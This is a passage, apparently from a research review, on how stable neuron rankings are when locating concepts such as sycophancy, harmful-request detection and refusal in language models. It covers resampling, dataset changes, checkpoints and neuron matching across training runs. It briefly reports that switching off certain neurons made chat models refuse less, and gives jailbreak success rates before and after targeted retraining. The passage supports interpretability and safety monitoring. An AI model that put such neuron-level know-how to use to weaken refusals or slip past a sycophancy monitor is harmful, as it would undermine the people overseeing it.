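A ranking can succeed even when agreement is low. Suppose 1,000 neurons track sycophancy equally well and any two of them correlate at 0.8, but the list holds only 100. Chance then decides which 100 come first in each half of the data. The two lists would share about 10 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05. Yet the average activation of one set of 100 would correlate with that of the other at more than 0.99, so a monitor could use either. Stability selection would reject nearly all 1,000 neurons despite the strong signal, because their average selection frequency would be 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.9.

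Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with 100 variables, 50 of which were relevant and correlated with each other at 0.8. They fitted elastic-net models to 100 bootstrap samples at different penalties. Two penalty settings gave the same misclassification rate of 14%, but the stability of the selected variables was 0.34 with one and 0.98 with the other. The more stable setting selected all 50 relevant variables in every sample, while the less stable one also selected many irrelevant variables. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a list is stable.

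Stable lists can also be incomplete. On similar data, Nogueira and colleagues tuned a lasso for accuracy alone and then for both accuracy and stability. Tuning for both reduced the number of irrelevant variables selected from 12 to 0, but the lasso still missed 39 of the 50 relevant ones, about as many as before.

VIP should be less affected by this than the lasso, because near-copies get nearly equal scores. They swap in and out of the list only when the cut-off falls in the middle of a group. In the example with 1,000 equivalent neurons, a top-1,000 list would be almost perfectly stable. Reporting the overlap at several values of $k$, such as 20, 100, 500 and 2,000, would show how stability depends on the cut-off.

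Another remedy is to report groups of units. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that selection frequency can also be computed for a set of related variables, by counting how often at least one of them is selected or how often all are. The researcher can form the groups from the activations alone, for instance by clustering neurons that correlate above 0.8, and should do so before looking at any ranking. Large groups are more likely to include a selected unit by chance. If 100 of 10,000 units are selected at random, a given group of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one. Shuffled labels again provide a fairer baseline.

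A third option is to compare directions instead of lists. For one component, this is the absolute cosine between the two weight vectors. For $K$ components, let $\mathbf{W}_A$ and $\mathbf{W}_B$ hold the NIPALS weight vectors from the two halves as columns. The singular values of $\mathbf{W}_A^\top\mathbf{W}_B$ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, and their mean square is 1 if the subspaces are the same and about $K/p$ if they are random. This comparison ignores rotations of the components, which leave the predictions unchanged. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use both a list and directions to describe a concept in their work on making Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama-3-8B. They rank SAE features by how strongly they favour the language, then use the differences between matched prompts to find a few dominant directions in each layer.

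Angles between weight vectors don't fully solve the problem of substitution. If one lasso puts all its weight on a neuron and another puts it all on a near-copy, the weight vectors are at right angles although the predictions are almost the same. The researcher can detect this by applying both fits to the same held-out texts and correlating their predictions. If the fits share few neurons but their predictions are highly correlated, this suggests the neurons are interchangeable. If the correlation is also low, the fits reflect different signals or mostly noise.

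### How many texts PLS weights need

Most research on how much data PLS needs for stable weights concerns brain scans. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of tables with a known association, then fitted both PLS and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which maximises correlation instead of covariance. When the true correlation between the tables' weighted sums was 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per variable to detect the association at least 90% of the time and keep the errors in its strength and weights below 10%. PLS needed more samples, and its requirement seemed to grow faster than the number of variables.

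Published studies have far less data, typically about 5 samples per variable according to Helmer and colleagues. The review *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* mentions a recommended minimum of 10 participants per variable and stricter proposals of 42 and 50, and finds that most studies have fewer than 10.

The rule of 50 texts per neuron does not give a serious estimate for the sycophancy example, where it would require 11.5 million texts instead of 2,880. The simulations behind the rule used at most 64 variables per table and did not cover the case of a single label. They also measured the error in the whole weight vector, and the top of a ranking can be stable with far fewer texts than the whole vector needs. In the earlier case of 200 relevant neurons, if the 1,440 texts in each half were independent, the cosine between the two weight vectors would be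 only about 0.10, but the same 200 neurons would almost certainly come first in both halves.

PLS weights can be stable across samples and still be wrong. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, PLS weights from separate small samples often resembled each other but were far from the true weights, while CCA weights from samples of the same size showed almost no similarity. The PLS weights tended towards the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, because PLS maximises covariance and a direction with large variance also has large chance covariances with any label.

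They found the same drift in real data. Using brain scans and questionnaires reduced to 100 principal components each, they compared PLS weights from groups with no members in common. With data on 20,000 people, the weights became almost identical as the groups grew. With about 1,000 people, agreement stayed at an intermediate level, and the weights resembled the first principal component in both datasets. They expect later components to need even more data than the first.

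Standardising the neurons doesn't prevent this drift, because it equalises the variance of single neurons and not of directions. If thousands of neurons respond to the subject of the question, their shared direction still has a large variance. Suppose one direction holds half the variance of the table and the rest is spread thinly over many others. With randomly shuffled labels, the weight vectors from two separate halves of the data would typically have a cosine of about 0.34, compared with 0.002 if no direction stood out. The researcher therefore needs a floor as well as a noise ceiling, and can get one by repeating the same splits with labels shuffled across questions. Only agreement above this floor is evidence that the ranking is related to sycophancy. Another quick check is the cosine between the weights and the first principal component.

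### Stability of a neuron's explanation

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, December 2025) applies the bootstrap to the related problem of finding which concept in a list of candidates, such as 1,198 words, best describes a given neuron in an image classifier. An existing method scores each concept by how well it matches the neuron's activations on a set of images, then picks the one with the highest score. Yan and colleagues resample the images 100 times, pick the best concept each time, and count how often each concept is picked. They then build a set of plausible concepts by adding the most frequently picked ones until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 resamples.

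The explanations were often unstable. The percentages in the table are the average share of resamples in which a neuron's most frequent concept ranked first, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the resamples.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.1) | 51.2% (5.9) | 53.7% (5.6) |
| NetDissect | 79.2% (2.1) | 91.3% (1.3) | 27.8% (7.0) |

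Neither method is more stable in general, since NetDissect has both the best and the worst result. Resampling takes little extra computation, because the model processes the images only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. A researcher testing a ranking can likewise record the activations once and refit the regression on each half.

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, but the measured frequencies are more useful. The bound assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and matches the neuron better than all the others by a fixed margin. Its proof treats the resamples as independent trials, although they all reuse the same images, and ends with a formula that differs from the one in the theorem.

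Their method finds the concept that fits a given neuron, while a ranking for sycophancy orders neurons by how well they fit that one concept. The results can differ even when both use the same scores. Suppose two neurons have the following correlations with two concepts.

| | Sycophancy | The letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Neuron 2's best explanation is sycophancy, but it ranks second for sycophancy, behind neuron 1, whose best explanation is the letter B. A neuron can keep the same explanation in all 100 resamples while its rank moves by thousands of places, because its rank also depends on the scores of 229,375 other neurons. The bootstrap for explanations is still useful once a neuron has a high selection frequency for sycophancy, because it can show whether another concept describes the neuron better. Yan and colleagues tested only vision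 models, although their definitions also cover SAE features and directions.

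## How rankings vary across datasets and analysis seeds

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 ranked the units of language models more than once and measured how far the lists agreed. None of them used VIP scores. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, looked for units that respond to harmful requests, so that they could retrain only those. To find the neurons behind skills such as coding, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked neurons by their contribution while the model performs the task. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, studied neurons that detect everyday concepts such as "cat". The fourth study concerns models that get stuck repeating themselves in long lists, and comes from Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*

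| Concept | Model | Units and score | Texts behind each list | What differed between the lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Ten chat models, 1–15 billion parameters | MLP gate and up values; probe weight | Harmful and benign prompts | Seed for training the probe | 0.63–0.91 |
| Harmful requests | The same ten | The same | The same | Source of the harmful prompts | 0.84–0.95 |
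| Writing code | Qwen3-4B | MLP neurons; contribution to the layer's output | 10 to 378 tasks | 10 tasks against all 378 | 0.58 |
| Writing code | Qwen3-4B | The same | The same | 300 tasks against all 378 | 0.92 |
| Everyday words | GPT-2 | Neurons; average precision | 100–500 sentences with the concept, 1,000 or 2,000 without | Random sample of sentences | About 0.8 |
| Repetition | Gemma 4 E4B and 31B | MLP neurons in one layer; gradient attribution | One generation | The generation, with the same prompt | 0.097 and 0.205 |

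The last row gives the overlap of the top 100, and the other rows give Jaccard overlaps. If the figures in the last row are shares of the list, they correspond to Jaccard overlaps of only 0.05 and 0.11.

### Random probes and fixed cut-offs

Behrouzi and colleagues trained a linear probe in each layer to separate harmful from benign prompts, using each unit's highest value over the prompt. In their main setting, they kept a unit if its weight was positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. They recorded the outputs of the gate and up matrices separately, so each MLP neuron counts as two units.

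When only the seed for training the probe changed, the overlap averaged 0.77 over the ten models, ranging from 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.91 for Llama-3.2-1B. The number of trained weights implies that the list for Llama-3.2-1B has roughly 700 of 262,144 units. Two random lists of that size would have an overlap of about 0.001, so chance explains almost none of the observed overlap.

The disagreement between seeds comes from the probe, since the model and the texts stayed the same. A logistic probe with a squared penalty has a single best solution, and every seed would reach it if training converged. Without a penalty, or if training stops early, the final weights depend on the random starting weights. PLS has no random start, so VIP rankings of the same table would have an overlap of 1 across seeds.

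Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation to redundant units and to units near the threshold. Suppose 100 units pass in every run, and another 60 are so close to the threshold that each passes half the time. On average, two runs then share 115 units and contain 145 distinct units between them, an overlap of 0.79. An overlap of 0.63, as in Qwen2.5-7B, would require about 160 borderline units for every 100 that always pass, and borderline units would make up nearly half of each list. A simple check would be whether the units missing from one list are just below its threshold.

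The exact threshold mattered little for the study's purpose. Before any retraining, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) succeeded 44.5% of the time. After retraining on the selected units, they succeeded 0.5% of the time with a threshold of two standard deviations, 1.1% with three and 3.7% with four. Lower thresholds, which gave longer lists with more borderline units, worked slightly better.

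A fixed cut-off can also become easier or harder to pass when the data change. Fedzechkina and colleagues counted a neuron as an expert on a concept if its average precision exceeded a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. An uninformative neuron's average precision is about equal to the share of sentences that contain the concept. With 1,000 sentences that lack the concept, this share is 0.09 if 100 sentences contain it and 0.33 if 500 do. Adding sentences that contain the concept therefore makes a cut-off of 0.5 easier to pass, so the lists of experts get longer. This could account for part of the rise in overlap that Fedzechkina and colleagues saw as they added such sentences.

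The changing baseline could also help explain why doubling the negative sentences to 2,000 lowered the overlap at strict thresholds. The researchers suggest two other reasons, which are that some negative sentences may mention related concepts and that a larger negative set may activate more neurons that respond to several things. Selecting a fixed number of units, rather than every unit above a fixed score, would remove the effect of the baseline.

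### How much averaging is behind each list

Wang and colleagues score a neuron by how much it adds to its layer's output. At token $t$, an MLP neuron with activation $a_j$ and output weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ contributes

$$e_j^{(t)} = a_j^{(t)}\,\mathbf{w}_j^\top\frac{\Delta\mathbf{r}^{(t)}}{\|\Delta\mathbf{r}^{(t)}\|},$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ is the sum of what all the neurons in the layer write to the residual stream. The score is a cautious estimate of the average of $e_j$ over tokens, the lower end of a credible interval. A neuron ranks high if it consistently pushes in the same direction as the layer as a whole. The method needs no concept label or comparison texts.

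They tested the stability of these scores on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python tasks. They ranked the neurons in each layer using subsets of the tasks, then compared the top 1% (about 97 of 9,728 MLP neurons per layer) with the top 1% from all 378. The subsets were nested, so the 300-task subset included the 200-task one. Each subset was also part of the full set, so the two lists share many of the same chance errors, which raises the overlap. At 378 tasks, the full set is compared with itself, so the overlap would be 1 even if the scores were pure noise.

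The size of this effect can be estimated. If tasks are independent and each has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $N$ of $M$ tasks differs from the average over all $M$ with variance $\sigma^2(1/N - 1/M)$. Two averages over separate sets of $n$ tasks differ with variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{2}{1/N - 1/M}.$$

| Tasks in the subset | Overlap with full list, MLP neurons | Overlap with full list, attention outputs | Size of two separate sets that would differ as much |
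|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 21 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 272 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 849 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2,908 |

An overlap of 0.92 is therefore roughly what two separate sets of 2,900 tasks each would produce. If the researcher split the 378 tasks into halves of 189, the MLP overlap would probably be a little below 0.8. That would still be high, but the estimate is interpolated from measurements that used a single random order of the tasks.

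The other extreme is to compute attribution on a single case. Lazaridis and colleagues studied Gemma 4 models that start repeating an entry when asked for a long list, such as all the episodes of a TV series. They recorded one stuck generation and scored each neuron in one layer by its activation times the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability. They repeated this for six stuck generations per model.

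For two generations from the same prompt, the rank correlation over all neurons in the layer averaged 0.056 for the E4B model and 0.122 for the 31B model. Low correlations over a whole layer are unsurprising when most neurons are irrelevant, but the overlap between the top 100 neurons was also low, at 0.097 and 0.205, though above the 0.01 or less expected by chance. The choice of layer was also unstable, as the layer with the strongest effect didn't match the researchers' original choice in any of the six cases for either model.

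Changing the prompt made little further difference. The top-100 overlap between generations from different prompts was 0.081 for E4B and 0.198 for 31B. By the logic of the noise ceiling, most of the disagreement comes from the individual generation rather than the subject of the list. One likely reason is that the score depends on the particular word the model repeats. With one prompt, the model often gets stuck on the episode title "The Message", and a neuron that promotes that title won't necessarily promote another.

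Averaging could bring these rankings much closer together. If each case gives the same underlying ranking plus independent noise, and two single cases correlate at $r$, then two averages over $m$ separate cases correlate at

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

Averaging over 100 cases would give a correlation of 0.86 with $r = 0.056$ and 0.93 with $r = 0.122$. These are rough projections from six cases per model. For E4B, the correlation between different prompts was 0.007, so even 100 cases would give only 0.41. Still, the projections show how the same model can produce unstable rankings from single texts and fairly stable ones from a few hundred.

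The number of tokens per text may matter too. Wang and colleagues normally score neurons on every token the model generates, about 98,560 in total for MBPP+. Suppressing the MLP neurons selected this way reduced MBPP+ accuracy from 82% to 3%. When they scored neurons on only the first token of each answer, suppression reduced accuracy only to 70%. They attribute the difference to the number of observations, but the first token often comes before any code, so the neurons active there may have a different function.

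### How different the datasets were

In the study of harmful requests, changing the dataset affected the lists less than changing the probe's seed. The average overlap was 0.90 between two collections of harmful prompts and 0.77 between seeds, and it was higher between collections in nine of the ten models. This may not reflect a real difference, because new texts would be expected to change the lists at least as much as restarting the probe on the old ones.

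This is likely because the dataset test held the rest of the probing set-up fixed, presumably including the seed, so both probes started from the same random weights. Plain gradient descent only changes a weight vector along directions in which the training texts have some activation, so if there are more units than texts, both probes keep part of their shared random starting weights. Changing the seed and the dataset together would probably give an overlap below 0.77.

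Both lists also used the same benign prompts, which came from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions. These differ from any set of harmful requests in subject, wording and probably length, so units that only distinguish reasoning questions from short practical requests would appear in both lists. Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that the units respond to harmfulness in general. A second set of benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as harmless questions about chemicals or locks, would provide stronger evidence.

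The everyday-word study has a similar limit. For each concept, language models wrote thousands of sentences, half from a prompt asking for stories and half from one asking for facts. The researchers drew eight random samples of these sentences and compared the resulting lists. Only the sample of sentences changed, so the overlap of about 0.8 is close to a noise ceiling.

They repeated the test with sentences written by GPT-4, Mistral-7B and an internal model, and found about the same stability each time. The overlap they describe is between samples, so it shows that each model's sentences give stable lists, but not directly that GPT-4's sentences and Mistral's give the same list. These three models only wrote the sentences, and the neurons tested all belong to GPT-2, so the result is not evidence of stability across the models being studied.

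Rankings change more when the texts differ more. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for Python tasks, mathematics problems and general text. Of the MLP neurons that appeared in at least one of the three lists, only 8.5% appeared in all three, compared with 26.4% for attention outputs. So at most about a fifth of each MLP list and half of each attention list consists of units that rank high on all three kinds of text. The attention lists may therefore be more stable partly because of general-purpose units, which rank high whatever the texts are about.

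These are different skills, so the low overlap is not a fault in the ranking, but it shows how much a list can change when two datasets for "the same concept" differ in subject. One remedy is to remove units from the list that also rank high on a reference set. Wang and colleagues removed neurons that were prominent on Wikipedia text from their list, then suppressed the top 1% for code. The effect carried over to HumanEval+, a coding test they had not used for the ranking, where accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. Accuracy on mathematics fell only from 94% to 85%. Using general web pages as the reference set changed no result by more than about three points.

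Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison available for sycophancy. The lists of attention heads for most other forms of sycophancy have a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 with their original top ten, while the list for "Are you sure?" has an overlap of only 0.25. A ranking based on one form of sycophancy may therefore fail on another for reasons that more data would not fix.

### Explicit concepts and subtle ones

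A sentence about cats contains obvious evidence of the concept, usually the word "cat". A question contains no such evidence of sycophancy, because the same user claim can make the model give in on one topic and not on another. The best neurons for sycophancy will probably correlate more weakly with the label, and weak correlations are harder to rank.

Suppose two neurons have true correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 with an explicit concept, and two others have true correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with a subtle one. The gap is the same in both pairs, but the standard error of a correlation $r$ is about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is smaller for strong correlations. With 360 independent questions and independent errors, the first pair would be ranked in the wrong order about 5% of the time and the second pair about 23% of the time. Many such swaps near the cut-off lower the overlap even though the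 model and the concept haven't changed.

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, also works better for some concepts, prompt templates and datasets than for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect is related to how clearly the activations of texts with the concept are separated from those of texts without it. The study concerns directions rather than lists of units, but both depend on the same difference between the two groups of texts, so weak separation should make a ranking less stable too.

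When the concept is uncertainty, the choice of label is another source of variation. Patel and colleagues changed only the threshold between confident and uncertain answers, and most of their error features changed group. A study that used entropy labels for one dataset and correctness labels for another would change the concept along with the texts, so the overlap would be hard to interpret.

### Useful edits from unstable lists

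Lazaridis and colleagues' rankings were unstable, but edits based on them still worked. In E4B, switching off three neurons in one layer reduced the number of generations that got stuck from 18 to 2 out of 96, on new random seeds and new prompts. Switching off random sets of three neurons from the same layer left about 15. In the 31B model, switching off 1,062 neurons reduced the number from 13 to 3, compared with about 9 for random sets of equal size.

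Lazaridis and colleagues used the ranking only to propose candidates. They then tried different edits on full generations, kept those that reduced repetition without much harm to other abilities, and based their claims on these tests. An unstable list is good enough for this if it contains more useful neurons than a random list does, because the tests remove the bad candidates.

The held-out prompts resembled the original ones, and all the repetition occurred on rewordings of four prompts the researchers had used to choose the edits. The models never got stuck on two new lists, the US states and the chemical elements, with or without the edits. The researchers also tested each model with and without its reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thoughts before answering. Only E4B's edit beat all five random sets in both settings, although the 31B model never got stuck on these prompts without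 reasoning, so its edit could not reduce repetition there. In the smallest model, the edit reduced repetition but also made long answers less complete.

Keeping only the units that appear in every list worked poorly as a remedy for unstable rankings in the 31B model. Without any edit, 13 of 64 generations got stuck. Switching off only the neurons that ranked high for both of two prompts left 9 to 11 stuck, while switching off 1,000 neurons from one prompt's list together with 100 from the other's left none. The researchers conclude that each prompt depends partly on its own neurons. But the shared sets contained only 10 to 33 neurons, so they may have failed because they were too small. A fair comparison would need sets of equal size.

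Consistency is more useful as a filter when the aim is to explain a mechanism. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how models trained on protein sequences recognise repeated segments. They analysed only the units that repeated searches consistently found, which in one model were 149 of 1,152 attention heads. This makes it less likely that they interpreted a head selected by chance, but it can exclude interchangeable units that each appear in only some of the searches.

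### What to expect from VIP rankings

The everyday-word study is the closest to a one-component VIP ranking, because average precision also scores each neuron separately against a label. The overlap for sycophancy will probably be lower than that study's 0.8, because the signal is weaker. The sycophancy example also has 229,376 candidate neurons, far more than GPT-2, so more irrelevant neurons can reach the top by chance.

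The numbers from Wang and colleagues are less likely to carry over. Their score depends on the size of a neuron's contribution, so neurons with large activations and large output weights will rank high in almost any sample of texts. VIP on standardised activations removes differences in scale and ranks neurons only by how they vary with the label. Ten coding tasks may be enough to find the largest contributors in a layer, but ten questions would be far too few to estimate a correlation. The benefit of averaging over more texts and the need to compare separate sets should still carry over.

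Near-ties at the cut-off should affect VIP as well. Additional components could make the list less stable than a plain correlation ranking, because each new component is estimated from what the earlier ones leave unexplained. A researcher can easily test this on existing activations by splitting the questions into halves, ranking the neurons in each half by VIP with one component and then with three, and comparing how much the top-ranked neurons from the two halves overlap in each case.

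A fair test across datasets would change every part of the sycophancy data that could make the same neurons rank high for reasons other than sycophancy. The second dataset needs different questions, subjects and ways of stating the user's opinion, as well as its own comparison set. If it reuses the first dataset's sentence "I believe the answer is (B)", neurons that respond to that sentence could rank high in both datasets, and the ranking would look more consistent than it is.

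## How rankings vary across checkpoints and training runs

Most of the comparisons so far held the model fixed, but developers keep changing their models. Checkpoints from one training run share their neuron numbering, so a researcher can compare the rank of neuron 512 before and after an update. Comparing rankings is harder for models trained from different seeds, because their neuron numbers don't correspond.

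### Why neuron numbers don't carry over to a new training run

A network with one input $x$ and two neurons is enough to show the reason. Let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad f(x) = 3h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

For $x = 2$ the activations are $(2, 1)$ and the output is $6 - 2 = 4$. If we swap the two neurons, moving each one's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight together, the activations become $(1, 2)$, the outgoing weights become $(-2, 3)$, and the output is still 4. The two networks give the same output for every $x$ because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But if a concept label follows $\max(0, x-1)$, the ranking puts neuron 2 first in the original network and neuron 1 first in the swapped one.

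In Llama, swapping two neurons means swapping their rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$, their rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ and their columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. The 14,336 neurons of a layer can be in any order without changing its output, and random initialization makes no order more likely than another. Two runs that learned exactly the same neurons would therefore still have them in unrelated positions. Their top-100 lists for one layer would share 100²/14,336 = 0.7 neuron indices on average, so the Kuncheva index would be about 0 even though the neurons are identical. Attention heads can be reordered in much the same way.

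### How neuron ranks change within one run

The most detailed record of neuron ranks over training comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zhou and colleagues scored neuron $i$ by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on texts from one domain, such as mathematics or medicine:

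$$I_i = \|\mathbf{w}_i\|\sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}\,.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its vector of output weights, and $p(t)$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, or zero if the expert isn't used. The score needs no concept label, and it measures how much a neuron contributes on mathematical text, not how well it separates mathematics from other subjects.

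They followed one model family, OLMoE, through pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant. To avoid relying on a single training recipe, they also studied the pre-training of OpenMoE and the post-training of Instella. For each pair of checkpoints, they ranked all the neurons in a layer on the same texts and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They did the same for whole experts, scoring each expert by the sum of its neurons' scores.

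| Checkpoints compared | OLMoE, neurons | OLMoE, experts | OpenMoE or Instella, neurons | OpenMoE or Instella, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in pre-training | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| First and last in pre-training | 0.34 | – | 0.45 | – |
| Base model and supervised fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Later steps of post-training | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

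Each step of pre-training changes the neuron ranking only a little, but the changes accumulate. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints also depends on how often the developers saved them, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.84 doesn't show that OLMoE is the more stable model.

Rankings of experts can miss changes among the neurons inside them. Zhou and colleagues selected 240 steps in OLMoE's pre-training where at most 5% of the routing moved between experts, yet the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90. On new text, 209 of these steps met both conditions again.

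During post-training, the ranking changes mostly in supervised fine-tuning, where the base model learns from example replies. Later steps, such as training on people's preferences between replies, hardly affect it.

To test whether the changes were real, the researchers measured them on one set of texts and checked their direction on another. By chance, 50% would go in the same direction on both sets. In OLMoE, 71% of all changes did, as did 89% of the largest 1%, so the largest changes are mostly real. In Instella's last two steps, the changes on the two sets correlated at only 0.15 and 0.18, so most of the small remaining changes were specific to the texts.

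These correlations are probably higher than a VIP ranking would show. A neuron's typical contribution depends largely on the size of its weights, which fine-tuning may barely alter. Its correlation with sycophancy can change a great deal while its typical contribution stays the same. The correlations also cover every neuron in the layer, so they are weak evidence about the top of the list, and both rankings in a pair used the same texts, so they shared chance errors. Sampling alone can change which neurons rank at the top. When Zhou and colleagues ranked one model's neurons on two separate sets of 64 documents from the same domain, the two top 6.25% groups shared only 58% to 74% of their members.

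### Whether concept units survive instruction tuning

Units linked to false answers seem to predate instruction tuning. *H-Neurons* (2025) trained classifiers on the neurons associated with hallucination in chat models, then applied them unchanged to the corresponding base models, where they still predicted hallucination. The weights of these neurons changed little during tuning, but their role may still have changed, because their input comes from other parts of the network that may have changed more. The classifiers' transfer is better evidence, but it shows only that the chat model's neurons are informative in the base model. A ranking made in the base model might still put other neurons first.

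A neuron can stay in the same circuit after tuning while its effect grows or becomes more one-sided. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compared neurons with the same index in base and chat models, focusing on those whose effect on the answer changes when another part of the network is disturbed. The same neurons responded in both versions, and in Qwen and Mistral models the response was larger after tuning. For one neuron in layer 31, it rose from 1.65 to 3.00 on the paper's scale. Two others had only a weak leaning in the base model but clearly opposed the model's answer after tuning. The researchers chose all these neurons for their behaviour in the chat models, which by itself would make their effects look larger there.

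How much of a list of units stays the same between checkpoints can depend on the model family. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) searched for "keystone" neurons, a small set with an outsized effect on the model. The base and chat versions shared most of these neurons in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3-MoE and Llama 3 families, but far fewer in Gemma 3.

Neurons can also separate two kinds of text before they control a related behaviour such as refusal. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between harmful and benign prompts. These neurons were concentrated in the last layers of both base and chat models. Switching them off made chat models refuse much less often, but in base models it mostly changed the content of the replies.

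The difference of group averages is the score most similar to one-component VIP, so a VIP ranking of a base model could also pick out neurons that track a concept but do not yet control the behaviour. A researcher who finds sycophancy neurons in base Llama should therefore repeat the ranking and the patching test on the chat model.

### When concepts become useful during training

A ranking made early in training may be of little use if the model doesn't rely on the concept yet. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) developed a related test in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* and applied it to eight checkpoints of seven models, the largest with about a billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they split a layer's activations into coordinates using each of four standard methods. They then searched for a small set of coordinates that preserved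 the model's predictions when they discarded the rest. They call such a set functionally sufficient.

When the researchers selected coordinates to preserve predictions, the median set used 6.6% of those available, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Reconstructing the activations required a median of 73%. Much of the variation in activations therefore seems to have little influence on the next token. This matters for PLS because high-variance directions can dominate its weights when data are limited.

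Bernas and colleagues report trends for whole layers, and these differ between models. The disturbance from discarding coordinates grew over training in the Pythia models but shrank in EuroBERT-210M. Despite its title, the study doesn't show when any concept appears, because the coordinates have no concept labels and the researchers computed new ones at each checkpoint without following any single coordinate over time.

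They also trained a map to translate each checkpoint's coordinates into those of the final checkpoint. This should be easiest from the final checkpoint to itself, but with two of the four methods, the earliest checkpoint gave better results than the final one in five or six of the seven models. The quality of the map must therefore affect the score, so a good or bad translation doesn't directly show whether concepts are continuous across checkpoints.

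A simpler method, for a researcher with a concept label, is to repeat the analysis at each checkpoint. It would be useful to record when the units first predict the label on held-out texts and when patching them first changes the answer, which could be much later. For sycophancy, the earliest possible checkpoint is the one where the model begins to pass the knowledge filter, because before then it has no correct answer to switch away from.

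### Matching neurons between training runs

Neurons from different runs have no common numbering, but a researcher can match them by running two models on the same text and seeing which neurons are active at the same tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* for five GPT-2 models that differed only in training seed. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match in each of those four.

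With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can be fairly good by luck. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer in the other models, which approximates a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is the average advantage of the real matches over the mixed ones:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

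where $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. For example, if the best real match averages 0.8 and the best mixture 0.25, the excess is 0.55.

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons were active on few tokens and usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma just before the current token.

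Neuron universality appears early in training and mostly lasts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked at five GPT-2 Small models after 25%, 50% and 75% of training.

| Excess correlation required | 25% of training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The choice of threshold affects the share of neurons counted as universal far more than the stage of training does. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were. Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others hardly changed them. That would be surprising if "all the others" means about 95% of the model's MLP neurons.

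Despite the low shares, the top neurons for a concept could still have counterparts in other runs. A neuron that closely follows one concept may be more likely than average to have a match, since universal neurons tend to respond to one thing. But all of this evidence comes from small models without chat training, so it is a weak guide to sycophancy in Llama.

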